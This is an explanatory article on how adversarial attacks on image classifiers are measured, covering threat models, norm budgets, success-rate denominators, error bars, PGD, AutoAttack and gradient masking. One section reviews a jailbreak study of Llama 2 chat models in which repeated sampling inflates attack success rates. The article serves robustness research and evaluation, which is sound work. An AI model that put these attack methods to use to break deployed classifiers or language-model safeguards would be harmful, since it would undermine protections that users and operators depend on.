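# How adversarial examples are evaluated under white-box, transfer and random-intervention attacks

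## Adversarial examples and three kinds of attacker

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. Most research concerns image classifiers. For example, an attacker might slightly change the pixels in a photograph of a dog so that people still see a dog but the model returns another label. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker could produce such inputs by optimisation, using the model's gradients.

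Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. This rate depends heavily on what model the attacker has access to. An attacker may have a full copy of the model under attack (the victim), only some other model, or no model at all, in which case the attacker changes the input at random.

### The attack as a search

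A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For an image, x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small, where y is the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

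An attacker turns this procedure around, holding the parameters fixed and varying the input to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write S for the set of changes that the attacker may make, and state the attack as

max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as a proxy for it. With two labels, the loss can rise to 0.69 without causing an error. Above 0.69, the correct label's probability is below one half, so the prediction is wrong.

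*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, the simplest way to search for adversarial examples. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The method changes every value by the same amount ε, increasing it where the gradient is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this process in many smaller steps.

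Two conditions separate an adversarial example from an ordinary mistake. The change must preserve the correct label, which only human judgement can establish for natural images. Most papers also require that the model classified the original correctly, though *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that practice varies. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason for this requirement, which is that an attacker could otherwise leave an already misclassified image unchanged and claim a success.

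### Norms and budgets

The set S usually contains all changes up to a fixed size, measured by a rule called a norm. If an attacker changes the pixel values of a three-pixel grey image from 100, 150 and 200 to 104, 147 and 200, the changes are 4, −3 and 0.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(16 + 9) = 5.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 4 + 3 = 7.

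An attack's budget, written ε, is the largest size the attack may reach, and its norm must be specified. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4, the attacker can raise all three pixels by 4, but this change has an ℓ2 size of 6.9 and so exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 5. Changing a single pixel by 5 is within that ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ therefore lets any number of values change, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that attacks must also clip their results to the range an image can hold, so a value of 3 can only end up between 0 and 11.

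*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares defended models under four common settings. Three limit the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation, to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and to 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. The fourth limits the ℓ2 size to 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker who changes only one value move it by 127 levels, while the ℓ∞ budget limits each value to 8.

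### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know and which changes they may make. Carlini and colleagues argue that claims about a defence cannot be tested without one. If nobody has specified which changes are allowed, a critic can always defeat the defence by painting a different object over the picture, and its designers can always reply that they did not mean that kind of attack.

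Attackers' goals divide mainly into untargeted and targeted. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier's output differs from the true label y, and a targeted attack succeeds only when the output equals a wrong label y* that the attacker chose beforehand. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so with the same knowledge and permitted changes, the best achievable targeted success rate cannot exceed the best untargeted rate. In some applications, only one kind of error matters. For example, a malware author wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as malicious.

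Rates measured under different threat models are not directly comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in robots and other physical systems, notes that success at triggering a hidden backdoor and the performance lost to an adversarial patch measure different risks. Even within image classification, rates are not directly comparable when the attacks differ in norm, goal or the attacker's knowledge.

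### White-box, transfer and query attackers

A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers still assume it by default when testing a defence because it enables the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of the defence, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues. An older argument from cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle, is that a system should stay secure when everything about its design except a replaceable key is public.

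A transfer attacker cannot inspect the victim model but has a surrogate, another model trained for a similar task. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the result to the victim unchanged. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate but cannot see the victim's parameters or gradients, or query the victim while building the example. Transfer can work because separately trained models share some weaknesses, but its success varies widely. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a repeated gradient-sign attack on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The altered images fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, which has a different design, 7.5% of the time.

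Query attackers also lack the victim's gradients, but they can send it inputs and read its outputs. In a score-based attack, they see the model's confidence scores and can estimate the gradient from how those scores change. In a decision-based attack, they see only the final label. One early decision-based method, the Boundary Attack, takes random steps but uses the victim's labels to decide which ones to keep. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

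Many authors call both query and transfer attacks "black-box", while *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls query attacks "grey-box" and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks, because a query extracts information from the victim model. Some attackers also use queries to train their surrogate model, which makes the two categories harder to separate. It is safer to list what the attacker had access to than to rely on these labels.

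### The random intervener

A random-intervention attacker draws a change at random from a stated distribution, applies it and checks whether the victim model makes an error. They have no gradients or surrogate model, and they don't query the victim to guide their choice of change.

Random changes to raw pixels make a weak attack, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain why. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights and changes each pixel by ε can choose the sign of every change so that all the effects add. This shifts the output by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With random signs, the effects mostly cancel and the expected shift is zero. If all the weights have the same size, a typical random shift is about εm√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so in that case the informed attacker shifts the output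 about 55 times as far as a typical random attack with the same budget.

Random changes are much more dangerous when the attacker applies them to something other than pixels. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents such an attack, CADE (Counterfactual ADversarial Examples), which intervenes on the causes and effects behind the data. The paper's motivating example is a loan application. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 a year and owes 10,000, a debt-to-income ratio of 0.25. An attacker who changes the income to 50,000 must also change the ratio to 0.20 to keep the application consistent. For images, CADE encodes the picture into a few meaningful variables, changes some of them, updates the rest to reflect the effects of those changes and generates a new picture. In the random version, the attacker adds noise to the chosen variables or assigns them new random values,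 without using a substitute model.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. CADE's random intervener does without the last two, but still has a causal graph of the variables, a view about which variables can change without changing the correct label, and an encoder and generator that Cai and colleagues trained on the same datasets as the victim models. The four categories don't include knowledge of how the data arise, and a label such as "no-box" would hide it altogether. A fair account of a random attack has to describe what the attacker used, in addition to stating that they had no model access.

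### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing θ to minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss that any δ in S can cause. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut the error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants. Adversarial training gives only partial protection and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended model. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% under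 AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Developers also have to choose S in advance, and the training does not guarantee protection against changes outside it.

### Beyond the norm

A norm-bounded attack keeps the change to the raw input within a budget. An unrestricted attack has no such limit. It may recolour an object, edit a face or generate a new image, as long as people would still give it the same label. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gave an early formal account of the difference. Song and colleagues generated images of digits from scratch and selected ones that a classifier with a mathematically certified defence got wrong. Human raters agreed with the intended digit for 88.8% of them. The certificate guaranteed that no attack with a pixel budget of 0.1 could succeed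 on more than 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues say they had not broken the defence, because the certificate covers only attacks within that budget.

Some unrestricted attacks still have a budget, but it applies in a latent space, the compressed code from which a generator produces an image. A small step there can alter thousands of pixels. Fazlija and colleagues count these attacks as unrestricted because they don't limit changes to the pixels themselves. CADE's image attacks are of this kind. Crude methods can also count as unrestricted attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) discusses an attacker who draws a line across a digit at a randomly chosen angle. NIST reports that researchers who examined 100 adversarial examples that had reached a commercial detector of phishing pages found cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

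If all the attackers may make the same changes, any adversarial example found with a surrogate or by a random draw was also available to the white-box attacker, so the true worst case is at least as bad as either result. This is why Carlini and colleagues hold that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. They show how weak the reverse inference can be with the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

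The argument holds only if the white-box search comes close to the worst case and the permitted changes are the same across attacks. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions. A random intervention that moves a shadow across a picture lies far outside a pixel budget of 8/255, so a model could resist every change within that budget and still fail on the moved shadow. Cai and colleagues report that CADE is "competitive" under white-box, transfer and random attacks, but whether that single description suits all three depends on how much of each result carries over to the others.

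## What an attack success rate counts and when two rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but researchers count both in different ways. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* gives the usual formula for untargeted attacks. If f(x) is the model's label for the original image, f(x′) its label for the attacked image and y the correct label, then

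attack success rate = (images with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) / (images with f(x) = y).

This formula leaves out any image that the model got wrong before the attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of models that combine sound, video and text, does the same. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) instead divides by all the images. Wang and colleagues do too, and they count every attacked image that the victim misclassifies, whether or not the attack caused the error.

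### The choice of denominator

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those. Of the 200 images it originally got wrong, 190 stay wrong under the attack and 10 happen to become right.

| | Right after attack | Wrong after attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before attack | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Wrong before attack | 10 | 190 | 200 |
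| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

The success rate is 790/1,000 = 79% over all images, and 600/800 = 75% over the images that the model first classified correctly. The two rates are close here, but an attack that changes nothing would score 0% by the second count and 20% by the first, because the model had already misclassified 200 of the 1,000 images.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model gets right both before and after the attack, here 200/1,000 = 20%. It is related to the second success rate by

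attack success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy,

where clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images. In this case, 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 75%. *RobustBlack* (2024) points out that the success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only when clean accuracy is 100%, and prefers the success rate because robust accuracy also depends on how good the model was to begin with. If one model starts at 95% and another at 70%, and an attack flips half of each model's correct answers, their robust accuracies are 47.5% and 35% although the success rate is 50% for both. Someone deciding which model to deploy will care more about robust accuracy, since users suffer from every error whatever its cause.

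The ten images that became right cause a smaller discrepancy when researchers have only the attacked images and must estimate the success rate from the drop in accuracy. Here the estimate is (80 − 21)/80 = 73.75% instead of 75%, because the ten corrections offset ten of the attack's successes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, checked this estimate on 36 models and 19 attacks. It was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, though it ranked the models consistently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) avoids the problem by attacking only images that the model first classified correctly.

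An attack success rate can consist mostly of errors the model already made on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues tested transfer attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet model, and most of their gradient-based attacks scored between 39% and 44%. Against an undefended VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the same attacks scored between 36.5% and 87.8%. If the adversarially trained model already misclassified almost 40% of the unaltered images, that would explain its narrower range, and the attacks would have added very few errors.

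### Targets and chance

For targeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* reports the share of all images that receive the attacker's chosen label. It picks this target at random from the wrong classes. Images the model already misclassifies without an attack rarely match the target, so they affect this rate much less than the untargeted one. Wang and colleagues' targeted attacks on the adversarially trained model succeed at most about 0.4% of the time, which supports the view that most of the 40% untargeted rate comes from images the model already misclassified.

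The same method can have a high untargeted success rate and a low targeted one. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, the one-step gradient-sign method had a targeted success rate below 3% in every setting, and larger perturbation budgets lowered the rate further. Repeating the step ten times gave a very good targeted rate on all the models.

The number of classes also affects what a success rate means. If an attack destroys all the information a model uses, and the model then guesses evenly among K labels, it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 98% for fifty. Cai and colleagues tested CADE on Pendulum, where the model sorts synthetic pictures of a pendulum and its shadow into 50 ranges of angle, and on CelebA, where it decides from a photograph of a face whether the person is young. A 90% success rate on Pendulum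 is lower than guessing would give, but on CelebA it requires an attack that consistently pushes predictions to the wrong label. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

Uneven classes also make success rates harder to compare. If 80% of the faces were young, an attack that made the model predict "young" for every image would cause errors on only 20% of them.

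### Error bars and paired tests

A success rate measured on a sample of images has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of images in the denominator. For a rate of 79% on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76.5% to 81.5%. For a rate of 75% on 800 images, the interval is 72% to 78%. With 1,000 images, the interval is widest at a rate of 50%, where it extends 3.1 points each way.

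This approximation fails near 0% and 100%, where many attack results lie. If a transfer attack fools the victim on 3 images in 1,000, the formula gives an interval that starts below zero. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI models, uses the Wilson interval for this reason. The Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 0.9% for 3 in 1,000, and from 99.6% to 100% for 1,000 in 1,000.

Confidence intervals account for random variation in which images are sampled, but they don't correct for an unrepresentative choice of images. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that non-adversarial noise changed the prediction of at least one model for 9,615 images, about half of those tested. An attack will look stronger on a test set that contains many of these images.

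When two attacks run on the same images, comparing their results image by image is usually much more precise than treating the two success rates as independent. Suppose attack A fools a model on 750 of 1,000 images and attack B on 720. If each rate came from a separate sample, the three-point difference would have a margin of error of 3.9 points, too large to tell which attack was better. McNemar's test is a paired comparison that uses only the images on which the two attacks disagree. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over a test that assumes independence, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives similar advice for language models.

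- If A alone succeeds on 40 images and B alone on 10, a split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 40,000 comparisons between equally good attacks. A is clearly stronger.
- If A alone succeeds on 215 and B alone on 185, a split at least this uneven would arise about 15% of the time. The difference could easily be luck.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives another example with 20 cases, of which the test ignores the 11 where the two methods agree.

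The overlap also determines how many images an attacker could succeed on by trying both methods, which is 760 in the first case and 935 in the second. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image before averaging, instead of reporting only the attack with the best average.

Random attacks have a second source of error, because a new draw can change the result on the same image. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the corresponding errors for language models, whose answers also vary from run to run. On its example test of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4% to between 1% and 2%. Averaging a random attack over many draws should help in the same way, but it is very different from counting an image as fooled if any draw succeeds.

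### Repeated attempts

If one try succeeds on an input with probability p, and tries are independent, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 0.05 for every input, the same attack on the same model succeeds on 5% of inputs with one try per input and on about 92% with 50 tries per input.

The one-try rate alone does not predict the rate after many tries. If half the inputs fail with probability 0.1 on each try and the other half never fail, the one-try rate is 5%, but 50 tries cause only about 50% of inputs to fail. For a given one-try rate, the rate after many tries is highest when every input is equally vulnerable.

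A success rate that counts an image as fooling the model if any of K tries works has to be reported with K and with who could make that many tries. A white-box attacker can test thousands of changes on their own copy of the model and submit only one that works. A random intervener has no copy, so they must either submit every draw to the victim or submit a single untested one. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying 10,000 or more random changes per image as a check on other attacks. If one in 2,000 random changes to an image fools the model, that image will almost certainly count as a success under this check, though an attacker with a single attempt would very likely fail.

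### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates are unsound for reasons like these. They study jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse, but most of their argument also applies to images. Each measured rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, and the purpose of comparing rates is to compare those quantities. They define each quantity by a threat model that specifies what counts as success, the distribution of the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's information and resources.

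Chouldechova and colleagues say that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. They give the example of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A larger trial would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. The second, measurement validity, requires that each measured rate accurately reflect the quantity it is meant to estimate.

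Their main example of incoherence concerns repeated attempts. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and 31% for a competitor, based on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 requests, drawing 49 responses per request under each of 49 settings for how the model samples its words. The one-response rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. Many requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one, which barely changed the average but made a success more likely over 49 responses. In another test, repeating unmodified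 requests 50 times gave a rate of 83%. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best of them on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that repetition alone accounts for much of the success credited to a sophisticated attack.

Validity can fail even when the definitions match. If a judge correctly recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is

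TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so its equal overall accuracy doesn't help.

### White-box, transfer and random rates in one table

Cai and colleagues report white-box, transfer and random results together. The table below shows their figures for CADE against one victim model, an undefended ResNet-50. The transfer attacks use a VGG-16 as the surrogate. The Pendulum figures are for the version of CADE that intervenes on all three available variables.

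| Dataset | White-box | Transfer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.4% | 98.9% | 87.6% |
| CelebA | 75.8% | 47.0% | 25.9% |

White-box, transfer and random-intervention success rates estimate different quantities. A white-box rate estimates the share of images on which some permitted change would cause an error. This estimate can be too low, because the search may miss a change that works, but it can't be too high. A transfer rate is the share of images on which changes computed on one particular surrogate also fool the victim. A random-intervention rate with one draw per image estimates the average probability that a draw from a stated distribution causes an error.

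Rates in the same row can still be compared for one purpose, to measure how much an attacker gains from access to a model, if the images, the victim and the permitted changes stay the same. On CelebA, the figures would then mean that white-box access nearly triples a random attacker's success rate. But random CADE may not meet the last condition, because the new value it assigns to a variable could be a larger change than the white-box budget allows. On Pendulum, the gap between 99.4% and 98.9% would amount to five images in a test set of 1,000, too few for McNemar's test to find a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

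The success rates of different attacks are comparable when the attacks have the same access, the same victim and the same permitted changes, including the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of images still classified correctly as the budget grows, because a single rate describes only one point on that curve. The curves of two models can cross. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, one adversarially trained model is more accurate than another under white-box attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. Success rates against different victims are comparable when the victims face the same attacked images and the researcher counts only images that all of them classified correctly before the attack.

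Ranking one attack's random rate against another attack's transfer rate is much harder to justify. Cai and colleagues do this when they describe random CADE as first or second among the transfer results on Pendulum. The rates show which procedure caused more errors without access to the victim, but not which method searches better, because the attackers had different knowledge and could make different changes.

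Averaging white-box and transfer success rates together can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Wang and colleagues generate their attacks on a ResNet-50 and include the white-box result on that same network in each attack's average. VA-I-FGSM, a repeated gradient-sign attack, then averages 32.3%, compared with 30.3% for the one-step method. Without the white-box results, the one-step method has the higher average, at 28.7% compared with 26.7%.

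Cai and colleagues don't state a denominator for the CADE figures, but the rates probably cover only images that the victim model first classified correctly. In their other results, several pixel attacks succeed only 0.2% of the time when transferred to the defended VGG-16 on CelebA. If that rate covered all images, the model would be 99.8% accurate at judging whether a person is young, which is hard to believe.

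The judge in image classification checks only whether the model's output differs from the original label. If an attack changes the correct label too, the judge counts a correct output as a successful attack. Suppose a pixel attack and an image-editing attack each truly succeed on 60% of images. The pixel attack never changes the correct label, but the editing attack changes it on a quarter of the remaining images, and the model correctly outputs the new label. The measured rates are then 60% and 70%, and only people looking at the images can discover that the additional 10% of images aren't adversarial examples.

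## White-box evaluation and the search for the worst case

A white-box search can miss adversarial examples, so its success rate is a lower bound on the share of images that the model would misclassify under some permitted change. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

For a few models, a mathematical certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy to set against the upper bound from an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The attack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. On harder datasets, models with certificates can be much less accurate. RobustBench, a public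 leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, but the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Most models have no useful certificate, so the evidence for their robustness depends on how well the attack searches for the worst case.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD repeats the gradient-sign step many times and measures the gradient again before each one. For an ℓ∞ budget, the update is

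x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y))),

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Proj moves the result back inside the budget. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the procedure in these steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
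3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Suppose a pixel value is 100, the budget is 8 levels and α is 3. If the random start puts the value at 101 and the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 104, then 107, then 110, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step takes the value back to 105. For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it exceeds the budget. With a budget of 0.5, a change of size 0.6 shrinks by a sixth in every pixel.

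The step size and the number of steps have to suit each other. Five steps of one level can't move a value all the way across an 8-level budget, which spans 16 levels from edge to edge. Very large steps jump back and forth over the point where the loss is highest. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, so 1,000 steps of PGD are not necessarily a stronger attack than 50.

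A restart repeats the search from a new random point, and the image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Restarts help when the loss has several peaks and a single run ends at one where the attack fails.

### The smallest successful change

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. In Tramèr and colleagues' notation, the Carlini-Wagner attack maximises

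L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and λ is a penalty on it. If λ is too high, the attack stays close to the original image and fails. If λ is too low, it succeeds with a larger change than it needs. The attack therefore runs a binary search, raising λ after a success and lowering it after a failure, and keeps the smallest change that worked.

Carlini and Wagner also replaced the cross-entropy loss. A classifier computes a score for each label and then converts the scores to probabilities. Their loss is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. With cross-entropy and ten labels, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can occur whether the prediction is right or wrong, so an attack can raise the loss substantially without changing the prediction.

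The result is a distance for each image instead of a yes or no. If the smallest changes found for four images are 1, 2, 3 and 6 levels, the success rate is 50% at a budget of 2 and 75% at a budget of 4. Like a success rate, these distances can only overstate the model's robustness, because a better search might find a smaller change.

### APGD and AutoAttack

Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's version of PGD, adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget, which let it explore the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, these are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it didn't do so at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best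 point found so far. Each step also keeps part of the previous movement, which stops the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. Where it did worse, it was mostly because the defence made the gradients misleading and an extreme step size happened to work.

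Croce and Hein also found that PGD can fail at any step size because the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. Suppose a model gives three labels scores of 10, 8 and 4, which makes the first label's probability 0.88. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the model's decisions, but it brings the first probability so close to 1 that the gradient is rounded to zero. They observed this in a CIFAR-10 defence, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

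Their remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides Carlini and Wagner's loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 8 and 4, the loss is −2/6, or about −0.33, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

AutoAttack combines APGD with two older attacks. Its four parts are:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
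- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB, a minimum-change attack that uses the gradients of the scores, again with nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack, a query attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Its settings are fixed, so developers can't make a defence look better by tuning the attack badly. On 49 defended models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack with 180 restarts, which needs much more computation.

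### The order test

If a white-box search succeeds on fewer images than a transfer or random attack with the same victim, images and permitted changes, it has missed some adversarial examples. For example, if the white-box search succeeds on 60% of the images and a transfer attack succeeds on 70%, then at least 70% are vulnerable, and the white-box search missed at least a seventh of the vulnerable images.

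Comparing the attacks image by image is a stricter test than comparing their overall success rates. If the white-box attack succeeds on 70% of images and the transfer attack on 60%, the rates are in the expected order. But if the transfer attack's successes include 5% of all images that the white-box attack missed, at least 75% of images are vulnerable.

Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 defences illustrate a violation. The figures are robust accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for the first model and 0.031 (about 7.9/255) for the other two.

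| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Adversarial training passes this check, since all three gradient-based attacks beat Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The level-set model, which has vanishing gradients, looks almost invulnerable to APGD on cross-entropy, but Square Attack and APGD with the other loss each break many more images. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point gives little information about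 points nearby. Square Attack beats every gradient-based part of AutoAttack on this model. RobustBench now lists the model's robust accuracy as 7.40%, after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The model still makes errors on slightly altered inputs, but its gradients don't lead an attacker to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs of it:

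- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example of the third sign. With an ℓ∞ budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the whole image, yet one model still had a robust accuracy of 16% under a repeated gradient attack.

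A violation can also result from too few steps or a poor step size. More steps and restarts should then raise the white-box success rate, whereas masked gradients usually require a different loss or a different way of estimating the gradient. A violation does not always mean that the defence is broken. Square Attack beat every gradient-based part of AutoAttack on eight of the nine digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, including the certified model. On that model, the best gradient-based attack left a robust accuracy of 94.88%. The certificate guarantees at least 93.32%, so that attack overestimated robustness by at most 1.56 points.

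Passing the test is weak evidence, because two poor searches can easily come out in the right order. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the five signs as a sufficient test, since some models with masked gradients don't show them. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) concludes only that its results are consistent with the absence of masking, because FAB and Square Attack broke no images in its models that APGD hadn't already broken.

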